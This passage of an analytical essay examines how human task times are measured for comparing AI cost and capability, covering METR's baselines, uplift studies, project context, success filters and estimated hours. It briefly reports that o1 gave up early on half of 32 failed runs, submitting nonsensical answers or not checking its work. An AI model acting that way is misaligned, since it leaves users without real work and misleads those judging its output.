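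Some developers refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them twenty. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. A third developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

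METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks this contributed to the problem, though it mostly blames developers' higher expectations of AI. Higher pay might bring some developers back, but it would make already expensive baselines cost more.

Developers are especially likely to hold back a task that AI finishes in two hours and a person in twenty, and such a task probably has a low number of tokens per human hour. A rate calculated from the remaining tasks would therefore make the AI look more expensive than it is. METR thinks it is also losing the developers who expect the most from AI, and those who still agree to work unaided may not have the same skills as everyone else. People who rarely write code by hand may also get slower at it, in which case an unaided hour in 2026 would contain less work than one in 2022.

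This might affect HCAST less, since METR chooses the tasks and contractors can't hold any back. But contractors can still turn the job down, and the evaluator has to check that those who accept don't secretly use AI.

One response is to measure tasks by how long they would have taken people before good AI tools existed. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes taking tasks with an estimated completion time for someone working without AI in 2022, then timing people who do them with the latest AI. Its example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated at 80 hours of unaided work. If an engineer with a coding agent finished it in four hours, the speed-up would be twentyfold. The post estimates that 50 tasks averaging an hour each would cost about $10,000 for every new model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. This method doesn't require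 anyone to work without AI, but the unaided time is only an estimate, and any error in it changes the calculated speed-up by the same proportion.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, used a design that doesn't need unaided hours. It randomly assigned people to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, a task much like one in RE-Bench. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 active hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

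Giving everyone the same task stops people from choosing work that suits the AI, and few developers would object to a study that lets them use the AI. The result is still preliminary, and it comes from a single optimisation task, which may suit AI better than research whose answers are hard to score.

A 1.8-fold speed-up in active time also doesn't reduce cost 1.8-fold, because token spending can differ between the groups. At $100 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $360. If the Fable 5 group's tokens cost $200 more per person up to that point, the net saving would be $160. If they cost $400 more, the faster group would cost $40 more per person overall.

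The pilot compares hours worked with Opus 4.6 to hours worked with Fable 5, so converting either into unaided hours requires another measurement. Suppose people work 1.5 times as fast with Opus 4.6 as without AI. Eight hours with Opus 4.6 would then equal 12 unaided hours, as would 4.4 hours with Fable 5. If an agent working alone reached the same result with 12 million tokens, that would be 1 million tokens per unaided hour, 1.5 million per hour with Opus 4.6, and 2.7 million per hour with Fable 5.

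## Familiarity with the project

A maintainer fixing a bug in a software package has a head start on an equally skilled outsider. Kwa and colleagues write that the maintainer remembers earlier bugs and can guess the cause, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

Knowledge like this counts as context only if the task description omits it and most outside experts lack it. Knowing how to use a common programming tool isn't context, even if the description leaves it out, because most outside experts already know how. A fact that only insiders know stops being context once someone adds it to the description. So how much context a task needs depends partly on how well someone has written it up.

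### METR's experiment on its own code

To test AI on ordinary work, METR took five recent issues (written requests for a change) from one of its internal code repositories. Its staff had to deal with them anyway, and the AI models couldn't have seen the solutions in training. One issue contained two unrelated requests, so METR split it, making six tasks. METR recorded how long the maintainers took, asked outside contractors to attempt the same work, and ran three AI models on all six.

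These tasks had no automatic scoring. Maintainers reviewed each solution as they would a colleague's pull request (a proposed code change). A solution scored 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if they had only minor quibbles, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rework.

| Issue | Maintainer's minutes | Contractor's minutes | Ratio | Contractor's score |
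|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| 9 (second part) | 5 | 69 | 14 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 19 | 0.75 |

METR's range of 5 to 18 times comes from these ratios. In total, the maintainers took 35 minutes and the contractors took almost six hours.

Issue 8, for example, only makes sense to insiders. Apart from its title, it is a single sentence pointing out that the "hierarchical bootstrapping" doesn't currently reweight runs. Someone who had worked on METR's statistics would know what that meant, where the code was and what the weights should be. The contractor had to work all of that out, and after 113 minutes had a solution that still needed changes.

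Four pairs of times from one repository is very little data. METR has no contractor times for the other two tasks, which took maintainers 20 and 235 minutes, so the experiment has no comparison for the only long task. The ratio of 5.7 for issue 8 would be higher if the contractor had finished. The contractor on issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of the task. The maintainers' times are also all multiples of five minutes, which suggests rounding, and rounding matters on tasks this short. If the maintainer spent 7 minutes on issue 1, the ratio falls from 16 to under 12. The ratio for issue 11 should be higher, since Kwa and colleagues mention that it took under five minutes.

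The ratios probably don't measure context alone, either. In a comment on the METR paper, machine-learning researcher Samuel Albanie attributes most of the gap to having already learned the project, but adds that METR's employees had presumably been selected for being good at such tasks. The contractors also seem to have lacked some general technical knowledge, since they asked things like "what is DVC?" and "what is bootstrapping again?" DVC is a tool for tracking data and the steps that process it, and bootstrapping is a standard way to estimate uncertainty by resampling data. Plenty of outside experts know both, so neither counts as context by METR's definition. A contractor who knew them would probably have been faster without knowing anything about METR's project.

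### A multiplier or an entry fee

*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* applies the 5–18x range to METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 50 minutes. The post compares METR's contractors to new hires on their first day and suggests that someone who knew the codebase might need only 3 to 10 minutes.

An insider should have much less of an advantage on the HCAST tasks than on METR's internal issues, because METR wrote the HCAST tasks to be self-contained. METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project, but it doesn't say by how much, and the internal experiment can't show this because its tasks are too different.

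A commenter under the post objected that the multiplier should shrink as tasks get longer. By the commenter's estimate, a newcomer who has to learn a project and then do a month-long task typically needs about two months, or perhaps six in a tricky field, but not 5 to 18 months. The commenter expected someone who already knew the project to do such a task two to four times faster at most. The post's author agreed that the gap should narrow but still thought the current figures needed a substantial discount.

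METR's four pairs fit the commenter's view fairly well. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, and these differences vary much less than the ratios do. The gap looks more like an entry fee of about 80 minutes:

> newcomer's time = time to learn the project + maintainer's time

If a newcomer needs an extra 80 minutes to learn the codebase, whatever the task, a 5-minute fix takes them 85 minutes, or 17 times as long as it takes a maintainer. A 20-minute fix takes 5 times as long, and a 235-minute job only 1.3 times as long. The last figure is probably too low, since a bigger job is likely to involve more of the codebase and so more learning. Three of the four tasks took maintainers five minutes, so we can't tell from these results how learning time grows with the size of the task. But the results don't support multiplying a week or a month of work by ten.

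### Why AI results followed the contractors' times

METR's usual curve predicts an AI's success rate from a task's human time, so the experiment can test which human time gives better predictions. The table below gives these predictions for the four tasks with both times, using each model's time horizon on METR's main tasks. The predictions assume that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is consistent with the range METR found, a quarter to a sixth.

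| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 minutes | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The contractors' times come much closer for all three models. Kwa and colleagues reached the same conclusion and suggest that time horizons better match the work of someone with little context.

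The match is rougher for individual tasks. Sonnet and o1 did very well on the second part of issue 9, while every model scored zero on issue 8. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten Python files, but the models never completed it in about 30 runs. An average score also gives partial credit, so it isn't quite a success rate.

Contractors often had trouble because they didn't know the tools, whereas the models consistently knew the tools but struggled to take account of the wider codebase. A contractor's time may therefore have predicted the models' success partly by luck. All three models date from 2024, and a model better at navigating a repository might do well on issues that still take a contractor over an hour.

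### The contractor or the colleague

The case for using contractors' times goes like this:

1. A human time should measure how hard a task is, so the person and the AI should start with the same information.
2. The AI starts with the task description and the files, and has never worked on the project.
3. A contractor starts in the same position, while a maintainer brings months of extra information.
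4. The contractor's time is therefore the fair reference, and the maintainer's time mixes the difficulty of the task with a head start.

*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* replies that most software development requires a lot of context, so METR is measuring the wrong thing. An employer with a bug to fix already employs a maintainer, and wouldn't normally pay a stranger for 81 minutes of work the maintainer could do in five. Kwa and colleagues accept this where cost is concerned. They write that for AI to compete on real work, its total cost, including extras such as code review, has to be lower than the cost of a maintainer doing the job.

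On small tasks, the cost of review can determine whether using AI saves money. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score a solution, though less on the easier issues. Suppose maintainers cost $144 an hour, an AI run costs $2, and half the runs produce an acceptable fix for issue 1. Each accepted fix then requires two runs and two reviews on average, which cost about $21. A contractor at $75 an hour would cost about $110 including one review, or about five times as much as the AI. But a maintainer would cost $12, or about $20 if a colleague reviewed the fix, so using the AI instead of a maintainer would save nothing.

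Timing contractors makes sense for measuring difficulty. If a maintainer fixes something in five minutes because they caused the same bug last year, those five minutes are a poor measure of how hard the problem is for anyone else. But an employer comparing costs needs to know what the work would cost without AI, and that depends on who would do it. A company whose only maintainer has left may have to hire a contractor, in which case the 81 minutes are the right figure.

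When an AI company estimates how many researchers its chips could replace, the right reference is usually a colleague who already knows the code, because the company wants to know how much the AI would add to its existing staff. If staff make a set of short fixes ten times as fast as contractors, fixes that would take contractors 1,000 hours would take staff only 100. An AI that makes those fixes therefore uses ten times as many tokens per staff hour as per contractor hour.

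The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because companies can give an AI more information than METR did. Albanie uses "context overhang" to mean the chat threads, emails, plans, records of conversations and history of earlier work that staff see and agents usually don't. Models can read this material far faster than people can, and Albanie predicts that models with access to it will gain most of the benefit people get from learning a project, though giving them sensitive information raises security problems. Still, a contractor's time is a fair comparison only for an AI that knows as little about the project as the contractor does.

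### Rerunning a laboratory's analysis

Research has the same problem, often more severely. *Quantifying Reproducibility in Computational Biology* (Garijo, Kinnings and colleagues, 2013) estimated how long a newcomer would need to reproduce a published analysis that matched existing drugs to proteins in the tuberculosis bacterium. The analysis compared the places on proteins where drugs bind, filtered out proteins that were similar overall, and then simulated how well each drug would fit. The people reproducing it were computer scientists with minimal knowledge of biology. They kept records of their work and put the total at 280 hours, including 160 spent learning the workflow and running the software.

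The published article left out much of what Garijo and colleagues needed. One program required settings that only the original authors had. The authors' scripts contained steps that the article didn't mention, and the input for the drug-fitting step came from a folder that only an expert user would have known to look in. Garijo's team judged that someone with minimal knowledge could have worked out only one of the fourteen steps without expert help, and that a novice in the field could have worked out seven. The original authors were available to answer questions, so the 280 hours already reflect some help from people who knew the project.

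Part of the newcomers' difficulty was a lack of skill. Garijo and colleagues distinguish between an original author, an expert in the field, a novice, and someone with no background in the field. Comparing an author with an outside expert would come closest to isolating the effect of familiarity with the project, but Garijo and colleagues didn't ask any experts to reproduce the work. They thought experts could do it from the article and the published materials, though some parts would take considerable effort.

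Suppose the original laboratory wants to rerun the analysis on updated data, and one of its members could do it in 20 hours (an invented figure, since nobody timed this). Those 20 hours don't measure how hard it is for an AI to reconstruct the method from the article alone, because the lab member doesn't have to reconstruct it. The newcomer's 280 hours are a better measure, although an AI that can't question the authors has a harder job than the newcomers did.

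If the laboratory is deciding whether to give the rerun to an AI, the relevant comparison is with the 20 hours its own member would need. Using 280 hours instead would include 260 hours that the laboratory was never going to spend. The laboratory would also give the AI the scripts and settings, so a test in which the AI gets only the article would overstate the tokens needed. A different group that wanted to use the method but had nobody who knew it might reasonably use the 280 hours.

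The laboratory can lose its advantage, though, and its own staff are a good reference only if the people who know the project are still there. By the time of the reproduction, the article's first author had moved to another research group and the licence for the drug-fitting software had expired, so the team had to adapt a replacement. *Better reporting for better research* (Kenall, Edmunds and colleagues, 2015) points out that Phil Bourne, one of the researchers behind the 280-hour exercise, was trying to reproduce work from his own laboratory. It also describes a case at the journal *GigaScience* in which reproducing a single table took about half a person-month, even though seven referees had already tested the work.

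### Paying to learn a project

A newcomer doesn't have to pay the entry fee every time. If the tuberculosis team had gone on to analyse another bacterium, it wouldn't have needed to spend the same 160 hours getting to know the method. Spreading the learning time over several similar tasks gives:

> average time per task = time on each task + learning time ÷ number of tasks

With 120 hours of other work each time, the average is 280 hours per analysis for one, 200 for two and 136 for ten. The real average would probably fall faster, because the team could reuse some of the code written in those 120 hours. A baseline from someone's first task therefore overstates the cost per task of hiring them for a series, and METR's contractors mostly worked on a project only once.

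A maintainer's five minutes leave out the time they spent learning the project, which the employer paid for as salary. Kwa and colleagues note that junior software engineers often take weeks to begin contributing economic value, and cite an estimate that onboarding can last from a few weeks to more than a year. For staff who stay, counting this time doesn't close the gap with contractors. If an engineer works 4,000 hours over two years and produces nothing in the first 167, each productive hour costs about 4% more. Losing the first 1,000 hours would add a third, which is still far below the 16-fold gap on issue 1. The learning time would matter a great deal for someone who leaves after two months.

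AI agents often have to relearn the project in every session. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) found that engineers expect junior developers to absorb feedback and improve, but see AI agents as static tools that need explicit guidance each time. The usual remedy is to write the context in files that the agent reads before starting. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) argues that documenting a decision this way replaces repeated review work with a one-time effort, and that notes from each finished feature help with the next.

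Suppose an agent uses 500,000 tokens to explore a codebase and 100,000 to fix a bug. If it explores the codebase again before each of twenty fixes, it uses 12 million tokens in total. If it explores once and then reads 30,000 tokens of notes before each fix, it uses 3.1 million. Both totals are accurate for the same model and bugs, so the number of tokens per fix depends on whether the agent had notes, just as the human time depends on whether the person knew the project.

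Someone also has to keep the notes up to date. *Agent READMEs* (2025) examined the history of such files in software repositories and found that developers keep revising them, unlike documentation that they write once and leave alone. If a maintainer spends three hours on the notes over those twenty fixes, the upkeep adds nine minutes per fix, which is longer than the maintainer took to resolve three of METR's four issues. An employer should count that time as part of the AI's cost. The notes are more worthwhile when tasks are longer or many agents share them.

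Leaving the notes out also has a downside, but it may not appear in a benchmark. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* gives the example of an agent that builds a refund feature and records times in the server's local time zone, because that is the common pattern in its training data, although the team had decided otherwise. The code looks plausible, and the team may only discover the mistake weeks later, when customers are using the feature. By then, an evaluator who relied on automatic tests could already have counted the run as a success.

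## Failed and abandoned attempts

A contractor spent 113 minutes on issue 8 in METR's own code without producing an acceptable fix. If issue 8 had been an HCAST task, METR would have left those minutes out of the task's human time, because it counts only successful baselines (a *success filter*). But an AI's failed runs still count toward its tokens per human hour.

The filter removes a lot of data. Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes, all from the roughly 460 attempts at HCAST, which is a success rate of about 62%. Dividing by all 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench gives only 51%, but the other hundred or so are presumably RE-Bench sessions, which people couldn't pass or fail. The HCAST rate may be a little higher than 62%, because the 174 attempts that METR left out seem to include some at tasks outside the study and some where people broke the rules. *Efficiency vs Capability in the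 Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a similar rate, 61%, for the whole of HCAST. On the SWAA tasks, which take seconds, people succeeded 236 times out of 249.

### Why METR leaves failures out

Ideally, an evaluator would know the share of people who have solved a task after one hour, two hours and so on. Kwa and colleagues' practical reason for not measuring this is cost, because it takes far more attempts than METR could afford. With four attempts at a task that half of people can do, the measured success rate has a standard error of 25 percentage points, so it could easily come out at 25% or 75%. Reducing the error to 10 points takes 25 attempts per task, or more than 2,400 for the study's 97 HCAST tasks, which is about five times as many as METR had.

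They also wanted to exclude failures whose causes don't apply to AI models. Some people lacked the right expertise for the task. Others gave up for unclear reasons, possibly because they were interrupted or got bored.

METR's payment scheme made this worse. It included bonuses for success, so contractors could gain by guessing quickly, or by giving up early and moving on to a task where they expected to earn more. Suppose, for illustration, that success on any task earns a $300 bonus. An hour into a hard task, a contractor thinks there is a 30% chance of finishing in another five hours. Continuing has an expected bonus of $90, or $18 an hour. If the next task offers an 80% chance of success in two hours, its expected bonus is $120 an hour. The contractor can expect to earn more by switching, even if they could have solved the hard task with enough time.

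METR's contractors probably failed more often than people would at work, because salaried engineers, unlike the contractors, can't usually swap a difficult bug for an easy one. Nobody knows how much more often, and Kwa and colleagues say only that a "substantial fraction" of the failures seemed to have causes like these.

The scheme also affects the times recorded for successful attempts. A lucky guess is recorded as a very fast success, while someone who would have succeeded after seven hours may quit after two and not be counted. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes the incentives as pushing HCAST times toward a lower bound on human time.

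### How the filter shortens long tasks

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. They expect the largest errors on long tasks, where the human success rate is often below 50%.

Some of this would happen even if nobody gave up early, because paid time is capped at eight hours. The table below shows the size of the effect if completion times are log-normal with a log spread of 0.7, so that people typically differ from the median time by about a factor of two. It assumes that everyone works until they succeed or reach eight hours.

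| Typical time with no limit | Share who finish within 8 hours | Human time after the success filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 98% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 84% | 3.3 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.6 hours |
| 16 hours | 16% | 5.5 hours |

The filter barely matters for a two-hour task, but it makes a 16-hour task look like a 5.5-hour one. A token rate based on the 5.5 hours would be 2.9 times too high. Giving the hardest tasks to the fastest people may compress the measured times further.

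A hard task may have no successful attempts to time. If each person has a 16% chance of finishing, four attempts will all fail about half the time. Only 110 of HCAST's 189 tasks had at least one successful baseline, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's newer collection use a value from an expert instead of a measured time. METR either couldn't obtain human times for these tasks or judged them invalid, for example because too few people had succeeded. Counting only successful attempts therefore partly determines which tasks have measured times, and the tasks without them are likely to be harder than average.

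### The human time horizon

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for their baseliners, the people whose task times define the scale. Using the same method as for AI models, they got about 90 minutes. One would expect roughly eight hours for people who had eight hours to work, since about half of them should finish a task within its typical time. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the paper, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so on a literal reading AI had already overtaken the baseliners.

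METR thinks the measured human time horizon is artificially low because many of the failures seemed to be caused by the pay scheme. It also warns that the human horizon isn't directly comparable to an AI's.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that time horizons should take more account of human failures. METR's time horizon uses a fixed 50% success rate, but people also fall below that rate on long tasks. Extending METR's human curve to month-long tasks gives a success rate of about 3%, so the post argues that a "human-level" AI shouldn't need to reach 50% on them. It proposes instead measuring the longest task on which an AI is still more reliable than METR's baseliners. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours but was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. On the post's measure, AI horizons had been doubling every 1.9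 months, compared with 6.8 months on METR's measure over the same period.

The post makes a reasonable case that an AI shouldn't have to meet a standard that people don't meet. The trouble is that its measure depends on where two nearly parallel curves cross. Write *h* for a 50% horizon and *β* for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two success rates are equal at a task length *t* where:

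> log t = (β for AI × log h for AI − β for people × log h for people) ÷ (β for AI − β for people)

If the AI's horizon is 2 hours and people's is 1.5, the curves cross at about 3 hours when people's success falls 60% as steeply as the AI's, at about 27 hours when it falls 90% as steeply, and at more than four trillion hours when it falls 99% as steeply. Something similar happened when the post's author added Claude Opus 4.5 and got a horizon of 444 billion minutes. The author warned against over-interpreting that number and calculated that the same model's horizon would be 35.9 minutes if people with better incentives did about twice as well on the longest tasks.

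A commenter suspected that Claude's result had more to do with surprisingly poor performance on some shorter tasks. Failing easy tasks flattens an AI's curve, as succeeding at hard ones does, so a model can move closer to the human slope by doing worse on easy tasks. The author agreed that Claude was slightly less reliable than the GPT-5 models on short tasks, but pointed out that it still beat the human baselines over a much longer range. The author answered the objection about incentives by arguing that imperfect data on people is a better guide to human-level performance than a threshold with no known connection to people. That may be true of the general idea, but a measure that can move from 36 minutes to 444 billion needs much better human data than METR has.

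The slower decline in people's success does show up in other analyses. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a fit by Hamilton that uses the curve

> success rate = exp(−(t ÷ s)^κ)

where *t* is the task's human time, *s* sets the scale and a smaller *κ* means a slower decline. Hamilton estimated *κ* at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. On tasks ten times as long as those they complete half the time, people would then succeed about 20% of the time, and the models between 0.4% and 6%.

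Zhao proves that a curve of this kind can't establish that people become less likely to fail the longer they work on a task, as they might if they are good at recovering from mistakes. Tasks with the same human time differ in difficulty, and averaging over easy and hard ones flattens the curve even if the risk of failure is constant within each task. Differences in expertise and willingness to carry on among METR's baseliners could flatten it further.

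### Counting failures on both sides

Human failures matter for cost even if they are a poor measure of ability, because employers generally pay for unsuccessful work too. The human equivalent of tokens per success is *hours per success*:

> hours per success = hours spent on all attempts ÷ number of successful attempts

Suppose four people attempt a task. Two succeed, after 2 and 3 hours, and two fail, after 1 and 6 hours. The success filter keeps only the successful attempts, and their geometric mean is √(2 × 3) = 2.45 hours. But the four people worked for 12 hours in total and produced two successes, which is 6 hours per success. Very little of the difference comes from using the geometric mean, since the ordinary average of the successful times is 2.5 hours.

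Now suppose an AI uses 1 million tokens per run and succeeds in half its runs, so it spends 2 million tokens per success. There are four ways to calculate the tokens per human hour:

| Tokens counted | Successful human attempts only (2.45 hours) | All human attempts (6 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only (1 million) | 0.41 million | 0.17 million |
| All runs (2 million) | 0.82 million | 0.33 million |

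The result is 0.41 million if failures are left out for both the AI and people, and 0.33 million if they are counted for both. The usual method counts the AI's failures but not people's, which gives 0.82 million and makes the AI look about two and a half times as expensive as when both are counted. METR's own price comparison avoids this asymmetry by comparing the AI's successful runs with people's successful attempts.

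The asymmetry can be partly defended on the grounds that METR's contractors failed for artificial reasons and the AI didn't, but AI models also give up. Kwa and colleagues looked at 32 of o1's failed runs and found that in 16 the model had abandoned the task early, either submitting a nonsensical answer or not checking its work. From the outside, that looks a lot like a contractor making a quick guess. But o1 would presumably do the same in a company's codebase, while an engineer on a salary would have less reason to. METR does leave out a small number of AI runs that failed because of problems with its own infrastructure, which are probably the closest equivalent to a person being interrupted.

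Six hours is the right human time for an employer who pays people to work separately and discards the work of those who fail, but few companies operate that way. An engineer who is stuck after six hours can ask a colleague, who can build on the work already done. If the colleague needs only one more hour, the company has paid for seven hours and has a working solution, whereas a benchmark would record a six-hour failure. Using hours per success also requires knowing which attempts failed. METR's scoring program checks this automatically, but at work a reviewer may have to spend time on it.

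For HCAST as a whole, a rough calculation is possible:

> hours per success = average time of successes + (failures ÷ successes) × average time of failures

METR left out 174 attempts and kept 286. If all 174 were failures, that is about 0.6 failures per success. If the failed attempts lasted as long on average as the successful ones, including them would add about 60% to the human hours and cut the tokens per human hour by 38%. The effect could be smaller, because some of the 174 weren't failures and people who gave up early spent less time. It could easily be larger on long tasks with more failures than successes. A better estimate would require METR to publish the hours spent on failed attempts at each task.

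### Abandoned attempts as minimum times

An analyst can use a failed attempt as a lower bound on how long the task takes, rather than ignoring it or counting all its hours as a cost. If someone stops after six hours, the task would have taken them more than six hours. Statisticians call such an observation *censored* and handle it with survival analysis, which is also used to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. METR (2026) acknowledged in its January note on time horizons that treating failed baselines this way would increase its estimates of task length.

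To apply the method, the analyst assumes a shape for the distribution of completion times and looks for the typical time that makes all the observations most likely. For the four people above, the quantity to maximise is:

> f(2) × f(3) × P(T > 1) × P(T > 6)

Here, *f* is the probability density at each successful time, and *P(T > 6)* is the probability that a person needs more than six hours. If times follow a log-normal distribution with a log spread of 0.7, the best estimate of the typical time is 3.9 hours. The AI uses 2 million tokens per success, which is about 0.52 million tokens per human hour. The success filter gives 0.82 million, and hours per success gives 0.33 million.

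Nearly all of the increase from 2.45 hours comes from the person who stopped after six hours. The person who stopped after one hour has little effect on the estimate, because almost everyone needs more than an hour for this task. Leaving that person out would only lower the estimate to 3.8 hours. It is sensible to give little weight to someone who tried the task briefly and left to earn a bonus elsewhere.

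The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of completion times. If people were equally likely to finish in any given hour, however long they had already worked, the estimated average would be 6 hours, the same as the hours per success.

The method also assumes that people who stop at a given point would have needed about as long to finish as others who were still working then. This is reasonable for someone who works until the eight paid hours run out, but wrong for someone who quits because they can see how much work is left. If the person who left after one hour would have needed 15, the estimate should be 5.5 hours, not 3.9. Since METR's pay scheme rewarded people for leaving tasks that looked long, this kind of error is likely, and even the corrected times may be too short.

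A lack of expertise causes the opposite error. If the person who worked for six hours had never used the necessary tool and would never have finished, their attempt is little evidence of how long a qualified person needs. Excluding it lowers the estimate to 2.6 hours. So the human time in this example could be from 2.6 to 5.5 hours, depending on why two people stopped. METR could in principle use its recordings of the HCAST baselines to sort the failures by cause and treat only the relevant ones as censored.

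Wrong answers are harder to classify. Someone who submits a faulty solution after six hours thinks they have finished, but they may be ten minutes from fixing it or may have misunderstood the problem entirely. At work, a failed test or a colleague's comment would prompt them to keep working, but on HCAST the attempt ends when they submit. Lucky guesses count as successes in the data, so no method of handling failures can correct for them.

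In the November 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the AI models' time horizons by 28–47%. If the human times of the tasks rose by the same proportion, tokens per human hour would fall by 22–32%. This conversion is rough because a time horizon depends most on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, while a cost comparison may involve much shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues had suggested that counting only successful attempts might also make AI progress look slower than it is, since it lowers the measured human times most for the longest tasks, but the doubling time hardly changed in the reanalysis.

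## Estimated and self-reported hours

If nobody finishes a task, an evaluator who wants to keep it has to estimate the human time. An *estimated time* is based on judgement instead of a clock. The estimate may come from the person about to do the work, the same person afterwards, someone who never does it, or an AI model.

| Source of the estimate | What it tends to leave out | Which way it tends to err |
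|---|---|---|
| The worker's forecast | Bugs, dead ends and interruptions | Too short |
| The worker's recollection | How the hours were really spent, and how long the work would have taken another way | Too high for time saved by AI |
| Someone else's estimate | Time to learn the project, or shortcuts a worker would find | Either way |
| An AI model's estimate | Shortcuts, and anything outside the text the model sees | Probably too long on hard tasks |

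The last column is a rough guide, because few researchers have checked estimates against a clock.

### Why the longest tasks get estimates

When METR has no usable baseline for a task, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes after consulting an expert, according to METR's post on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). For some tasks, METR instead uses the time from one of its trial runs. These times at least come from real attempts, but METR's own staff did many of the runs and probably knew more about the tasks than a contractor would.

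The share of tasks without usable timings has more than doubled since the 2025 paper:

| Tasks without a measured time | 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 21 of 169 (12%) | about 66 of 228 (29%) |
| All except the SWAA tasks, which take seconds | 21 of 103 (20%) | about 66 of 162 (41%) |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 8 of 14 (57%) | 26 of 31 (84%) |

METR more than doubled the number of long tasks in January, but the number with measured times fell from six to five. Those five may be the RE-Bench tasks, since the new suite contains exactly five of them, and METR fixed their human time at eight hours in advance. If so, METR hasn't measured how long people take to finish any task of eight hours or more.

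Researchers estimate the hours for long tasks, rather than timing people, mostly because of cost. Long tasks take more hours per attempt, and more of the attempts fail. At $100 an hour, if failed attempts last as long as successful ones, one success costs about $125 on a one-hour task that 80% of people finish and about $48,000 on a 160-hour task that a third of people finish. An expert can estimate the hours for either task in an afternoon.

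Long tasks matter most for comparing current AI with researchers. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take that number literally, partly because long tasks more often have "guesstimated" human times. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were estimated to take a human more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A model at that level succeeds on most of the tasks that METR has timed people doing, so the tasks that could distinguish it from a better model mostly have estimated times.

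Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes each task's difficulty as the time human testers took to finish it. That is true of most of METR's January tasks but of few of the long ones, which readers of news reports may not realise.

### Forecasts and recollections

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Their forecasts leave out the unforeseen steps that cause delays. A token rate that uses a worker's own forecast as the human time will therefore usually be too high.

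Recalled hours should be more accurate than forecasts, since the delays have already happened. But people often want to know how long a job would have taken without AI, and someone who used AI never experienced that. In METR's 2025 trial, the best-known test of such impressions, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The times they logged for each task showed that work with AI took 19% longer.

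If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, it would take 76 minutes with AI according to the developers' forecast, 80 according to their recollection and 119 according to their logs. Someone who spends 119 minutes on the task with AI and believes that AI saved 20% will conclude that it would have taken 119 ÷ 0.8, or about 149 minutes, without AI. That estimate is 49% too high, which makes the tokens per human hour a third too low.

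The three-month saving claimed for the brain-imaging analysis is a recollection of this kind. It could be right, but the trial is a good reason to distrust it, because the developers had worked on their projects for years and still misjudged the direction of the effect.

The slowdown itself is out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that recent models speed developers up substantially. Many developers now also use agents on several tasks at once, which presumably makes their recollections less accurate. Someone who supervised four agents all afternoon may have little idea how much time they spent on each task.

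Logging time after each task is much better than giving an overall impression at the end of a project. In the trial, the same developers did both, and only their overall impressions suggested that AI saved time.

OpenAI's cost comparison for GDPval also relies on reported hours. Professionals built the tasks from their own work and reported how long each took, about seven hours on average. OpenAI multiplied those hours by typical wages to get the human cost. It found AI to be about a hundred times cheaper, a gap so large that an error in the hours hardly matters. If people needed half as long, AI would still be about fifty times cheaper.

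It matters much more once someone has to check the AI's work. Imagine a seven-hour task at $50 an hour, so the human cost is $350. An AI attempt costs $4, and a professional spends two hours ($100) reviewing it. The AI's work is good enough 40% of the time, and otherwise the professional does the whole task from scratch:

> expected cost with AI = $4 + $100 + 0.6 × $350 = $314

Trying the AI first saves $36. If the task actually takes only 5.6 hours, the human cost is $280, the expected cost with AI is $272 and the saving falls to $8. If it takes less than about 5.2 hours, trying the AI first loses money. An error in the hours that would hardly matter when costs differ a hundredfold can therefore change whether using the AI is worthwhile.

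### Task writers' estimates in APEX-Agents

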